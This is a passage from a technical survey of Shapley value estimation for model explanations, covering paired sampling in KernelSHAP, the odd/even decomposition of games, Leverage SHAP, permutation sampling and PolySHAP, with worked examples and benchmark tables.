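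This does not imply that pairing lowers the variance of each Shapley value estimate, although Covert and Lee conclude that it does. The diagonal of G describes the individual entries of the sampled vector, whereas C combines these entries to produce the estimates. For example, suppose a model outputs +1 when at least two of three features are present and −1 otherwise. The complement of a coalition always has the opposite value, so its value is known without running the model. In the unbiased estimate, the complement adds the same term as the coalition, so a pair gives no more information than one draw. For the same number of evaluations, pairing therefore doubles the variance of every estimate.

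### Samples needed with and without pairing

In practice, pairing helped on all four datasets that Covert and Lee tested. They explained 100 predictions from each dataset, with 100 runs per prediction, and compared how many samples each estimator needed to bring its mean squared error below a fixed threshold. The table gives these numbers relative to the best estimator:

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | BRCA |
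|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased version | 380.63 | 176.45 | 17,437.44 | 90.40 |
| Unbiased version, paired | 128.60 | 90.61 | 422.17 | 40.44 |
| KernelSHAP | 12.74 | 7.41 | 13.74 | 2.49 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

BRCA is a dataset of breast cancer subtypes, from which Covert and Lee used 100 randomly chosen genes. The model for BRCA was a logistic regression, while the models for the other three datasets were ensembles of decision trees. On average, KernelSHAP needed about nine times as many samples without pairing as with it, but the factor ranged from 2.5 to almost 14. Pairing also helped the unbiased version, most of all on the German credit data, but even with pairing, it needed at least 40 times as many samples as paired KernelSHAP.

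Covert and Lee also applied pairing to estimators for SAGE and Shapley Effects, two methods that explain a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and all the estimators converged faster. With pairing, the unbiased version for SAGE was slightly faster than the original regression, so the large gap in the table does not hold for every kind of game.

The theorem does not cover the original KernelSHAP, for which Covert and Lee found a comparable condition hard to derive. Mayer and Wüthrich later proved that, in large samples, n pairs never give a larger covariance than n single draws. But n pairs take twice as many evaluations, so this result does not show whether pairing is worth the extra evaluations.

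### The odd and even parts of a game

Five years after Covert and Lee's paper, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, gave a general explanation of why pairing works. Any game can be split into two parts:

- The odd part, [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)]/2, changes sign when one replaces S with its complement.
- The even part, [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)]/2, stays the same.

The value v(S) is the sum of an even part, (v(S) + v(Sᶜ))/2, and an odd part, (v(S) − v(Sᶜ))/2, and the Shapley values depend only on the odd part. If S contains s of the d features, including i, the Shapley formula for φi multiplies v(S) by (s − 1)!·(d − s)!/d!. It multiplies v(Sᶜ) by the same number with a minus sign, because Sᶜ has d − s features and does not contain i. Each pair therefore affects φi only through v(S) − v(Sᶜ), and the even part cancels. Earlier researchers had found the same fact in a different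 form by writing games as sums of Fourier terms.

The cancellation in the formula requires all the coalitions. With independent draws, a sample usually contains S without Sᶜ, so the even part stays in the estimate as noise. Pairing makes it cancel within the sample. For the unbiased version, the terms from S and Sᶜ combine into

β̌i = T/d + 2H · [ average over the pairs of (zi − s/d)·(v(S) − v(Sᶜ))/2 ]

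which contains only the odd part.

In KernelSHAP, the gap between the additive function u and v at a coalition S has an even part e and an odd part o, so the gap is e + o at S and e − o at Sᶜ. The squares of these two gaps sum to 2e² + 2o², with no term that multiplies e by o, so the sum of squares separates into an even and an odd problem. The two constraints fix the even part of u, because they make u(S) + u(Sᶜ) equal v(all) + v(none) for every S, so the coefficients depend only on the odd problem. Fumagalli and colleagues prove this separation for a broad class of regressions with symmetric weights, including ones built entirely on the odd part. In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for Gaussian processes, where modelling only the odd part gives the same Shapley estimates from half as many observations.

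In the four-feature game v = 4·z1 + 2·z2 + 6·z1·z2 + 12·z2·z3·z4, the additive function with the Shapley values as coefficients is u = 7·z1 + 9·z2 + 4·z3 + 4·z4. Its values for a coalition and its complement always sum to 24, so its even part is 12 everywhere. The seven pairs compare as follows:

| S and Sᶜ | v(S), v(Sᶜ) | Even part of v | Odd part of v at S | Odd part of u at S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
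| {1}, {2,3,4} | 4, 14 | 9 | −5 | −5 |
| {2}, {1,3,4} | 2, 4 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| {3}, {1,2,4} | 0, 12 | 6 | −6 | −8 |
| {4}, {1,2,3} | 0, 12 | 6 | −6 | −8 |
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 12, 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| {1,3}, {2,4} | 4, 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| {1,4}, {2,3} | 4, 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The odd parts of u and v differ by at most 2, whereas the even parts differ by 3 to 9. The kernel-weighted sum of squared gaps between u and v is 139.5, and the odd part contributes only 9 of this. (Fumagalli and colleagues omit the factor d − 1 from the kernel and use the weights 1/(C(d, s)·s·(d − s)), which give a total of 46.5 and an odd part of 3.) Most of the misfit therefore does not affect the Shapley values, and paired KernelSHAP removes that part from the estimation error.

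### When pairing helps

Pairing can also increase the variance, because each pair takes two evaluations but is only one independent draw. In large samples, the variance of KernelSHAP with independent draws is the sum of two terms, one from the odd part of the residual v − u and one from the even part. For the same number of evaluations, pairing removes the even term and doubles the odd one. Pairing therefore lowers the variance of an attribution whenever the even term is larger than the odd one, and at worst it doubles the variance.

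In the four-feature game, the variances of the four attributions sum to 576 for a single draw, of which 37 comes from the odd part and 539 from the even part. Pairing reduces the total to twice 37, or about 73. The table compares this with the unbiased version, with all variances scaled to one coalition evaluated:

| Estimator | Independent draws | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 576 | 73 |
| Unbiased version | 571 | 416 |
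| Unbiased version, with 100 added to every v(S) | about 122,000 | 416 |

KernelSHAP's variance falls by a factor of almost eight, close to the average that Covert and Lee measured. The unbiased version gains much less because its noise comes from the whole odd part of v, including the additive component, which KernelSHAP fits exactly. Adding a constant to every coalition value changes only the even part, so pairing removes the large variance that the constant causes in the unbiased version. This may explain some of the improvement on the German credit data.

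The model with outputs of +1 and −1 is the opposite extreme. It has no even part, so pairing doubles the variance of KernelSHAP too. The same happens with a majority vote among any larger odd number of features. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that pairing may not help, because it halves the number of independent rows in the regression.

Their experiments suggest that such cases are uncommon in practice. They used models for text, images and tables, with 14 to 101 features, and regressions with interaction terms. Sampling without pairs gave larger errors on every dataset they compared, with budgets of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 coalitions. The separation also explains why Olsen and Jullum gained accuracy by repairing the SHAP library's incomplete pairing. The even part still adds noise at any coalition size that the library leaves unpaired.

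### Exact values for two-way interactions

If a game contains only single-feature terms and two-way interactions, paired KernelSHAP returns the exact Shapley values from a small sample. For a two-way term, the difference between a coalition and its complement is

zi·zj − (1 − zi)·(1 − zj) = zi + zj − 1

The product zi·zj cancels, leaving a linear function. Half of this difference is the odd part, in which each feature has a coefficient of 1/2, matching the Shapley value's equal split of an interaction. Single-feature terms are also linear after subtraction. The odd part of the whole game is therefore additive, and the regression fits it exactly once there are enough pairs to determine the coefficients.

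Mayer and Wüthrich proved this result in 2025. With the efficiency constraint, d − 1 pairs are enough if they provide independent equations. A model with 30 features then needs only 58 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, compared with about 1.07 billion for the full regression. Mayer and Wüthrich state that any d − 1 linearly independent coalitions are enough, but this condition is slightly too weak. With four features, {1}, {2} and {2,3,4} are linearly independent, but {1} and {2,3,4} are complements, so these coalitions provide only two of the three pairs needed.

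One can check the result by dropping the three-way term from the four-feature game. This leaves 4·z1 + 2·z2 + 6·z1·z2, whose Shapley values are 7, 5, 0 and 0. Suppose the sample consists of {1}, {2}, {3} and their complements. Three pairs determine the three free coefficients, so the regression matches every difference exactly. For a single feature, this means that

βi = ½·[ v({i}) − v(none) ] + ½·[ v(all) − v(all except i) ]

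so the estimate is the average of what the feature adds when it joins first and when it joins last. Feature 1 adds 4 when it joins first and 10 when it joins last, which gives 7. Feature 2 adds 2 and 8, which gives 5, and feature 3 adds nothing either way. The total is 12, so nothing remains for feature 4. The estimates 7, 5, 0 and 0 are exact.

With the three-way term restored, the same three pairs give 7, 11, 6 and 0 instead of 7, 9, 4 and 4. This term adds 12 when feature 2 or 3 joins last and nothing when it joins first, so averaging the two gives each feature 6 instead of 4. Feature 4 gets the rest of the total, which is zero. The difference z2·z3·z4 − (1 − z2)·(1 − z3)·(1 − z4) still contains products of features, so no additive function can match it on every pair.

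The exact result applies to some commonly used models, such as ensembles of decision trees with at most two splits on the path to any leaf. No term in such an ensemble involves more than two features, so with a baseline or marginal background data, the game has only two-way interactions. This holds if the explained output is the sum of the trees' outputs, not a probability calculated from it.

Mayer and Wüthrich also propose using the result as a test. If every choice of d − 1 suitable pairs gives the same estimates, they conclude that the game has no interactions beyond two-way ones. But this agreement shows only that the odd part is additive. For example, a four-feature game that equals 1 when the number of features present is odd and 0 otherwise has three-way and four-way interactions. Each coalition in this game has the same value as its complement, so every set of pairs gives estimates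 of zero, which are the correct Shapley values.

### Paired permutations

Pairing also works for permutation sampling, which adds the features one at a time in a random order. The paired version also adds them in the reverse order and averages each feature's two contributions. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single order and its reverse give exact Shapley values when a game has only two-way interactions, a property that the SHAP documentation had stated without proof. Each of two interacting features comes after the other in exactly one of the two orders, so it receives the whole interaction once and none of it the other time, which averages to half.

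Permutation sampling that pairs each order with its reverse is closely connected to the regression. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 passes through {1}, {1,2} and {1,2,3}, and its reverse passes through {4}, {3,4} and {2,3,4}, which together form three complementary pairs. In the four-feature game, averaging each feature's contributions over the two orders gives 7, 11, 0 and 6, and paired KernelSHAP gives the same values from the same six coalitions. With larger samples the methods differ, because permutation sampling averages many such estimates while KernelSHAP fits one function to all the pairs.

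This difference matters for feature 1, which takes part only in a two-way interaction. Averaging any order with its reverse gives feature 1 exactly 7, however the other features interact with each other. Paired KernelSHAP does not guarantee this. From {2}, {3}, {4} and their complements, it estimates 1, 11, 6 and 6 for the four features. The three-way term makes the estimates for features 2, 3 and 4 too high by 2 each, so the efficiency constraint makes the estimate for feature 1 too low by 6.

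Mayer and Wüthrich describe a related advantage of permutation sampling, which they call additive recovery. If a game is a sum of separate games on non-overlapping groups of features, any single order gives the exact total for each group, even without its reverse. This is because features outside a group do not affect its members' contributions, which add up to the value of the whole group. In a test with nine features in three groups, one group had a true total of −0.7954. Paired permutation sampling gave this total from a single order and its reverse, whereas paired KernelSHAP gave −0.9400 from 100 samples.

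In another test, two of five features interacted only with each other. Permutation sampling gave both of their Shapley values exactly after one order and its reverse, while paired KernelSHAP's estimate for the first was −0.8593 after 100 samples, compared with a true value of −0.8153. The same two orders gave estimates for the other three features that were still far off, such as 1.4810 for a true value of 0.5998.

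Additive recovery does not make permutation sampling more accurate overall. Mayer and Wüthrich compared the two paired methods on a ten-feature game in which v is the exponential of an additive function. Permutation sampling had clearly smaller standard deviations for the same number of samples. But by their count, an order and its reverse take 20 coalition evaluations, while a KernelSHAP pair takes two. After they adjusted for this, KernelSHAP had the lower variance.

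## Sampling by leverage scores

Paired sampling determines which coalitions are sampled together, but the Shapley kernel still determines how often each coalition size is sampled. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2025) call the kernel probabilities a heuristic and replace them with leverage scores, a standard tool for choosing rows of a large regression. They knew of no finite-sample accuracy guarantee for KernelSHAP, but they proved one for their own variant, Leverage SHAP.

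### What a leverage score measures

A row's leverage score is how much its fitted value rises when its observed value rises by 1. For example, a regression with one coefficient, y ≈ b·x, might have four rows with x = 1, 1, 1 and 3. Least squares sets b to Σx·y / Σx², and Σx² is 12 here. Raising y by 1 in the last row raises b by 3/12 and the row's fitted value by 9/12, so its leverage is 0.75. The other rows each have a leverage of 1/12. The four scores sum to 1 because leverage scores in general sum to the number of free coefficients, and this regression has one.

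Musco and Witter also describe leverage as a maximum share. A row's leverage is the largest fraction it can contribute to the sum of squared fitted values, over all choices of coefficients.

This second definition explains why sampling by leverage preserves the fit. To estimate the total from L random rows, one divides each sampled squared value by L times the row's probability, which makes the estimate correct on average. With k free coefficients, a row of leverage ℓ has probability ℓ/k. The row accounts for at most a share ℓ of the total, so after the division a single draw contributes at most k/L of the total, whatever the coefficients are. Because of this bound, once L is well above k, the sampled sum is likely to be close to the full sum for all coefficients at once, so the coefficients that minimize the sampled sum also nearly minimize the full sum.

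### A closed form for 2^d − 2 rows

Computing leverage scores normally requires the whole matrix, because a row's score depends on all the other rows. The Shapley regression has 2^d − 2 rows, so even writing down the scores would take exponential time. Musco and Witter avoid this by deriving a formula for the scores.

The efficiency constraint has to be removed first, because leverage scores apply to unconstrained regressions. As before, each coefficient is the equal share T/d plus a deviation, and the deviations sum to zero. A coalition of size s then contributes a row with the entries √μ(s)·(zi − s/d), where μ(s) is the Shapley kernel. For deviations that sum to zero, the weighted cross-product matrix only multiplies by (d − 1)/d, so its inverse multiplies by d/(d − 1). The leverage of S is therefore

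ℓ(S) = d/(d − 1) · μ(s) · Σ (zi − s/d)²

The s features in the coalition each add (1 − s/d)² to the sum, and the other d − s features each add (s/d)². Together they make s·(d − s)/d. Inserting the kernel cancels everything except the binomial coefficient:

ℓ(S) = μ(s)·s·(d − s)/(d − 1) = 1/C(d, s)

The Shapley formula gives the same result. Raising v(S) by 1 raises the Shapley value of each member of S by 1/[s·C(d, s)]. The coalition has s members, so the fitted value u(S) rises by 1/C(d, s). With four features, the leverage is 1/4 for single features and triples and 1/6 for pairs.

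Each coalition of size s has a leverage score of 1/C(d, s), and there are C(d, s) of them, so the scores for each size sum to 1. Leverage sampling therefore draws a size uniformly from 1 to d − 1 and then picks that many features uniformly at random, without listing the coalitions. Musco and Witter find the result intuitive in retrospect, because the Shapley formula also gives every size the same total weight.

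### Comparison with kernel sampling

The two schemes are nearly the same for small models and very different for large ones:

| Sizes drawn | Kernel sampling | Leverage sampling |
|---|---|---|
| d = 4, size 1 | 4/11 | 1/3 |
| d = 4, size 2 | 3/11 | 1/3 |
| d = 4, size 3 | 4/11 | 1/3 |
| d = 100, sizes 1 and 99 together | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| d = 100, sizes 40 to 60 together | 8.2% | 21.2% |

Sampling by leverage scores changes only the probabilities with which coalitions are drawn. Each draw is weighted by μ(s) divided by its probability, a ratio proportional to 1/[s·(d − s)], so the estimates still converge to the Shapley values. With equal weights, the estimates for the four-feature game would converge to 7.3, 8.9, 3.9 and 3.9 instead of the Shapley values 7, 9, 4 and 4.

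Leverage score sampling draws medium-sized coalitions more often than kernel sampling does, but gives each of these draws less weight. With 100 features, a draw of 50 features gets about a twenty-fifth of the weight of a single-feature draw. The sum of (zi − s/d)² is about 25 times as large for the 50-feature coalition because it splits the features evenly instead of separating one from the other 99. This exactly offsets the lower weight, so all draws have the same potential influence on the fit. Under kernel sampling, the draws have equal weights, so the rare medium-sized ones have far more influence than the rest.

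In the four-feature game, leverage sampling barely reduces the variance of the regression estimates. Scaled to one coalition evaluation, the total variance falls from 576 to 558 with independent draws and from about 73 to 72 with paired draws.

Leverage scores don't minimize the variance in every game, because the best probabilities depend on the residuals (the gaps between v and the best additive function), which nobody knows in advance. If the residuals were equally large at every coalition size, the best probability of a size s would be proportional to 1/√[s·(d − s)], which lies between kernel sampling and leverage score sampling. Kernel sampling can be more accurate than leverage score sampling if the residuals are largest at the extreme sizes. Leverage scores have the advantage of giving reasonable protection against high variance without any knowledge of the game.

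### The Leverage SHAP algorithm

Leverage SHAP combines the new probabilities with pairing and with sampling without replacement, so no coalition takes up the budget twice. For a budget of m coalitions, it works as follows:

1. Evaluate the empty and the full coalition, and compute the equal share T/d.
2. Find the number q for which min(C(d, s), q), summed over the sizes 1 to d − 1, equals m − 2. This q is the expected number of coalitions of each size. Sizes with fewer than q coalitions are included completely.
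3. For each size s below d/2, include every coalition independently with probability min(1, q/C(d, s)), and add its complement. If d is even, a coalition of size d/2 has a complement of the same size, so draw only from those that lack one particular feature. Otherwise the same pair could come up twice.
4. Evaluate the coalitions, and give each one the weight μ(s) divided by min(1, q/C(d, s)).
5. Find the deviations by weighted least squares and add T/d to each.

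The program draws the number of coalitions of each size from a binomial distribution, then picks that many distinct coalitions of that size at random. This avoids deciding separately whether to include each coalition, which would take exponential time. Sampling and solving take on the order of m·d² operations, in addition to the model evaluations.

With ten features and a budget of 100, q is about 11.1. The sample contains all 20 coalitions of sizes 1 and 9 and, on average, about 11 of each size from 2 to 8. The SHAP library also includes those 20 but chooses the rest according to the kernel, which gives roughly 15 coalitions of size 2 and 9 of size 5. The two samples are similar at this scale.

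Like Olsen and Jullum's corrected weights, the weights in step 4 divide the kernel weight by the probability that the coalition enters the sample. In Leverage SHAP, this probability reaches 1 for every coalition when the budget is large enough to cover them all. The weights are then those of the full regression, and the estimates equal the Shapley values.

The number of sampled coalitions is random and only averages m. By default, shapiq instead fixes the number of coalitions of each size at its expected value, so the total never exceeds the budget. According to shapiq's documentation, Musco and Witter did the same in their released code and reported experiments. They prove their accuracy theorem only for the random version but expect it to hold for both.

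### The accuracy theorem

Let F(β) be the kernel-weighted sum of squared gaps between v and the additive function with coefficients β, taken over all 2^d − 2 coalitions. The Shapley values φ minimize F among the coefficients that satisfy the efficiency constraint. Musco and Witter prove that the Leverage SHAP estimates β̂ satisfy

F(β̂) ≤ (1 + ε)·F(φ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, if m is on the order of d·log(d/δ) + d/(ε·δ). "On the order of" means up to a constant factor, which the theorem leaves open.

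Each of the two terms comes from one step of the proof. The first is the number of coalitions needed for the sampled sum of squares to be within 50 percent of the full sum for every additive function. The second comes from the residuals, whose effects on the coefficients cancel exactly in the full regression but only approximately in a sample. The proof bounds the average squared size of what remains, then applies Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its average. This introduces the factor 1/δ, so halving the failure probability δ doubles the second term.

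For d = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the two terms are about 760 and 20,000, before multiplying by the constant. The main experiments used around 1,000 coalitions for models of this size, so the theorem is not a practical guide to choosing a budget. It does show that the number of coalitions needed for a given relative fit grows almost linearly with d, even though the total number grows exponentially.

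Musco and Witter describe this dependence on d and ε as near-optimal for regressions in which observations are hard to obtain. More complicated methods can remove the logarithm, but it is unclear how to apply them efficiently to a matrix with exponentially many rows. *PolySHAP* (2026) restates the theorem for sampling with or without replacement and with or without pairs, so the theorem doesn't explain any improvement from sampling without replacement or in pairs. The theorem also doesn't prove that leverage sampling beats kernel sampling. In later analyses, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives sufficient sample sizes for the two schemes that differ only by logarithmic factors, and *Adalina* (2026) derives bounds of the same order for unbiased KernelSHAP under both.

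### From a good fit to good attributions

A nearly optimal value of F does not guarantee accurate attributions, because even the best additive function may fit badly. For any coefficients that satisfy the efficiency constraint,

F(β̂) = F(φ) + (d − 1)/d · ‖β̂ − φ‖²

where ‖β̂ − φ‖² is the sum of the squared errors. In the four-feature game, the equal division has an F of 153, against an optimum of 139.5. It therefore meets the theorem's condition for ε = 0.1, although it contains no information about which features matter.

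Musco and Witter turn the theorem into a bound on the attributions themselves:

‖β̂ − φ‖² ≤ ε·γ·‖φ‖²

Here γ is the ratio of what the best additive function misses to what it explains beyond an equal division. The numerator is F(φ), and the denominator is the kernel-weighted sum of squares of the fitted deviations. Musco and Witter omit the factor d − 1 from the kernel. With their kernel, the four-feature game has a numerator of 46.5 and a denominator of (‖φ‖² − T²/d)/d = (162 − 144)/4 = 4.5, so γ is about 10.3.

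With ε = 0.1, the bound on the squared error is 0.1 · 10.3 · 162, or about 167. This is useless, because estimating zero for every feature would give a squared error of only 162. The proof contains a sharper version with ‖φ‖² − T²/d in place of ‖φ‖², which lowers the bound to 18.6. Dividing T equally among the features still satisfies this bound, with a squared error of 18. Guaranteeing a squared error below 1 percent of ‖φ‖² with the sharper version requires an ε of about 0.009, which makes the second term of the theorem more than 11 times as large.

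With pairing, only the odd part of the game affects the estimates. The odd part accounts for 3 of the 46.5, so applying the bound to it alone improves the ratio from 10.3 to 0.67.

The models that Musco and Witter tested were also closer to additive than the four-feature game. Musco and Witter trained 100 models on each of four datasets with 4 to 12 features and found median values of γ between 0.27 and 0.40. In at least three quarters of the models, γ was at most 1.03. They also constructed games with 10 to 16 features in which they set the value of γ. The attribution errors of KernelSHAP, the SHAP library and Leverage SHAP all grew with γ. As the theorem predicts, the relative excess in F did not grow with γ.

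No efficient method can guarantee, for every game, that each estimate is within a fixed factor of its Shapley value. A game may be zero for all coalitions except one, and until that coalition is evaluated, the results are the same as for a game that is zero everywhere. Finding that coalition can take about 2^d evaluations.

### Experiments on eight datasets

Musco and Witter trained XGBoost models on eight datasets from the SHAP library, with between 4 and 101 features. Tree SHAP supplied the exact Shapley values. They ran each estimator 100 times at budgets from 5d to 160d coalitions and measured the squared error divided by ‖φ‖². The mean errors with 10d coalitions were:

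| Dataset | d | KernelSHAP | Leverage sampling, unpaired | KernelSHAP, paired | SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 4 | 0.026 | 0.0332 | 0.00343 | about 0 | about 0 |
| California | 8 | 0.0266 | 0.0237 | 0.00081 | 0.00342 | 0.000311 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.0553 | 0.049 | 0.00437 | 0.0093 | 0.0023 |
| Adult | 12 | 0.0673 | 0.0531 | 0.00607 | 0.00989 | 0.00477 |
| Correlated | 60 | 0.0465 | 0.0308 | 0.0107 | 0.0117 | 0.00716 |
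| Independent | 60 | 0.0264 | 0.0163 | 0.00453 | 0.00474 | 0.00288 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0604 | 0.0357 | 0.00754 | 0.00758 | 0.00532 |
| Communities | 101 | 0.12 | 0.067 | 0.0249 | 0.0233 | 0.0156 |

Leverage SHAP had the smallest mean error on every dataset except IRIS, where it tied with the library because the budget covered all 16 coalitions. It also did better than permutation sampling, whose mean error was 0.0118 on Adult and 0.0312 on Communities. But the errors of individual runs overlap. On Communities, the middle half of the Leverage SHAP runs had errors between 0.006 and 0.023, compared with 0.010 to 0.033 for the library.

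After taking square roots, the typical error on Communities was about 12 percent of the length of the attribution vector for Leverage SHAP, 15 percent for the library and 35 percent for plain KernelSHAP.

Musco and Witter report an average error reduction of 50 percent relative to the SHAP library, across all budgets and datasets except the cases in which both methods were exact. Their appendix describes the underlying figures as ratios of mean absolute errors, but at a budget of 10d the figures match the ratios of the squared errors in the table. Halving the squared error reduces the typical error by about 29 percent.

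The average also depends heavily on the small datasets. On California, Diabetes and Adult, the squared error of Leverage SHAP averaged 26 percent of the library's. On the four datasets with at least 60 features it averaged 64 percent, so the typical error was about 20 percent smaller. If variance falls in proportion to 1/m, the library would need roughly one and a half times as many coalitions to match this accuracy. This reduction is useful, and it matters more than the larger gains on the small datasets, which have at most 4,096 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all.

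### Where the improvement comes from

In the table, plain KernelSHAP and the unpaired version of leverage sampling appear to differ only in their sampling probabilities, so comparing them shows the effect of that change alone. Both evidently draw with replacement, since neither is exact on IRIS even with 40 draws from 14 coalitions. Leverage sampling reduced the mean error by 11 percent on California and Diabetes, 21 percent on Adult, 34 to 41 percent on the two 60-feature datasets and NHANES, and 44 percent on Communities. The gain grows with the number of features, as one would expect from the way the size probabilities diverge.

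Pairing had a larger effect than the choice of sampling probabilities. On Communities, it reduced KernelSHAP's error from 0.12 to 0.0249, almost a factor of five, while leverage sampling without pairs reduced it only to 0.067. On Adult, pairing reduced the error by a factor of 11. Adding the complements is therefore the better first change to an unpaired implementation.

Sampling without replacement matters most when the number of samples approaches the total number of coalitions. Musco and Witter found that it improved Leverage SHAP when the number of features was small, whereas pairing improved it in all settings. With 60 or more features, medium-sized coalitions are so rarely drawn more than once that preventing repeats helps little.

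On California, Diabetes and Adult, paired KernelSHAP was more accurate than the SHAP library, even though it sampled with replacement. The library does not pair coalitions that contain exactly half the features, which may explain the difference. These coalitions exist only when the number of features is even, as it is in all three datasets, and they make up a large part of the sample when there are few features. On NHANES and Communities, which have odd numbers of features, the two estimators performed almost equally. Part of Leverage SHAP's advantage on the small datasets may therefore come from a fixable flaw in the library. Musco and Witter do not mention the library's L1 penalty, which could also affect its results at these budgets.

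All the models were tree ensembles, because the experiment needed exact Shapley values for up to 101 features. The algorithm works with any model, but the improvement could be larger or smaller for neural networks whose features interact more.

### Noisy coalition values

Coalition values are often estimates, such as averages over a sample of background rows. To imitate this, Musco and Witter added normally distributed noise to every coalition value, with standard deviations up to 1. Leverage SHAP matched or outperformed plain KernelSHAP and the library at all noise levels. Among all the variants, only leverage sampling with replacement did better, slightly and only on NHANES. When they measured F instead of the attributions, no method was consistently best on the four small datasets.

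The noise in this test was independent across coalitions, so it does not represent the usual background error, which comes from using the same sampled rows for every coalition. The test is closer to using a model with random outputs or drawing new background rows for each coalition.

### Use in later work

Other researchers have adopted the method, though often not to test its advantage over KernelSHAP. Lee and colleagues use Leverage SHAP as one of three estimators to show that their restrictions on impossible inputs work with any of them. *ShaplEIG* (2026) proposes an estimator that draws its first d + 1 coalitions by leverage, then selects each later one based on the results so far. The paper cites the strong performance of leverage sampling in recent benchmarks as its reason, but preliminary experiments did not show that the choice of initial coalitions mattered much.

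*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) applies Leverage SHAP to games based on causal models and compares it with another estimator, Regression MSR, instead of KernelSHAP. The paper appears to involve Witter, so it is not an independent test. At the smallest of four budgets, the mean relative squared error was 0.15 for Leverage SHAP and 0.35 for Regression MSR. At the largest, Regression MSR had a slightly lower error, 0.0048 against 0.0062.

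Leverage sampling can also affect the time per evaluation. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) reports that estimators that favour very small and very large coalitions, as KernelSHAP does, tended to take longer per evaluation than those that draw sizes uniformly. This depends on the game, since coalition size usually doesn't affect the running time when each coalition value comes from running a fixed model on hybrid inputs.

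*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) applies the same weights outside regression. The method starts from a formula by Guillermo Owen, in which every other feature joins independently with probability t, and the expected marginal contribution of feature i is averaged over all t from 0 to 1. For a fixed t, nearly all random coalitions have a size close to t·(d − 1). To spread the sample more evenly, the method weights each size by the inverse of its number of coalitions, then corrects for the changed probabilities when computing the average.

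## Fitting more than a linear function

Pairing and leverage sampling change which coalitions KernelSHAP evaluates, but the estimator still fits an additive function. Its sampling error comes from the residual, the part of the game that this function misses. A function that misses less should therefore give more accurate estimates from the same coalitions. According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, many seemingly different estimators, including weighted averages and regressions, share the same main source of error, which depends on how they draw coalitions and on what their fitted function misses.

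The fitted function must have Shapley values that one can compute without going through all 2^d coalitions. For an additive function, they are the coefficients. Polynomials and decision trees also qualify.

### Adding interaction terms

The method PolySHAP adds products of features, such as z1·z2, to the regression. Its coefficients, including those of the products, must sum to T = v(all) − v(none). After fitting, each product's coefficient splits equally among the features in it:

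φi = βi + Σ βQ/|Q|

where the sum runs over the products Q that contain feature i, and |Q| is the number of features in Q. This is the same equal split that gave the Shapley values of the four-feature game v = 4·z1 + 2·z2 + 6·z1·z2 + 12·z2·z3·z4.

Suppose the regression for this game includes the four features and the products z1·z2 and z2·z3·z4. The coalitions {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} and {1,2} have values 4, 2, 0, 0 and 12, which give coefficients of 4, 2, 0 and 0 for the features and 6 for z1·z2. The constraint then sets the coefficient of z2·z3·z4 to 12. The fit matches the game on all 16 coalitions, so the conversion gives the exact Shapley values 7, 9, 4 and 4. KernelSHAP, with equal weights on the same five coalitions, gives 7.75, 5.75, 5.25 and 5.25.

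With a real model, nobody knows in advance which products matter. Choosing the wrong products makes the estimates noisier but doesn't change what they converge to. If the only product included is z1·z2, the regression on all coalitions gives coefficients of 0, 2, 4 and 4 for the features and 14 for the product. The product's coefficient should be 6, but it includes part of the missing three-way term. The conversion still gives 0 + 7 = 7, 2 + 7 = 9, 4 and 4.

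*PolySHAP* proves that this works for every game and every list of products. At the least-squares solution, no permitted change to the coefficients improves the fit, including changes to the single-feature coefficients alone. The polynomial's residual therefore has no effect on the additive regression. Fitting an additive function to the polynomial gives the same coefficients as fitting one to the game, so the polynomial and the game have the same Shapley values.

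### The price of each order

A polynomial of order two includes all d(d−1)/2 pairs of features, and one of order three also includes all d(d−1)(d−2)/6 triples. The number of terms rises quickly:

| Features | Pairs | Triples | All terms up to order three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 91 | 364 | 469 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 4,525 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 34,220 | 36,050 |
| 101 | 5,050 | 166,650 | 171,801 |

The regression needs at least about as many coalitions as terms. With m coalitions and t terms, solving it takes on the order of m·t² + t³ operations. For 30 features, 20,000 coalitions and terms up to order three, this is about half a trillion operations, compared with about 18 million for the additive fit. When the budget is too small to include every product of a given order, PolySHAP can include only some of them.

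### Why pairing already covers order two

*PolySHAP* also proves that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same Shapley estimates as a second-order polynomial fitted to the same pairs. This holds for every game, including games with higher-order interactions, provided that the sample contains the complement of every coalition in it and determines all the coefficients of the second-order polynomial.

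The result follows from splitting a game into its odd and even parts. The odd part of z1·z2 is additive, so adding pairwise products improves the fit only to the even part, and the even part has no effect on the Shapley values.

The second condition requires at least d(d−1) coalitions, because each pair of coalitions provides only one equation for the even part. With 30 features, this is 870, whereas KernelSHAP can run with about 31. With fewer than 870 coalitions, many second-order polynomials fit equally well. But if the sample determines KernelSHAP's coefficients, these polynomials differ only in their even parts, so they have the same Shapley values.

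In experiments with paired samples, polynomials of orders three and four also gave identical estimates. Fumagalli and colleagues later proved that, with pairing, going from any odd order to the next even order never changes the estimates. The first useful step beyond paired KernelSHAP is therefore to include three-way products.

*PolySHAP* reports tests on 15 games with 8 to 101 features, using 30 predictions for each. Without pairing, every increase in the polynomial's order reduced the error once the budget was large enough. With pairing, the third-order polynomial was the most accurate method on five datasets with 8 to 30 features. With 60 or more features, the budget of at most 20,000 coalitions was enough to fit terms for only a small share of the triples, and the improvement was modest.

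### Fitting only the odd terms

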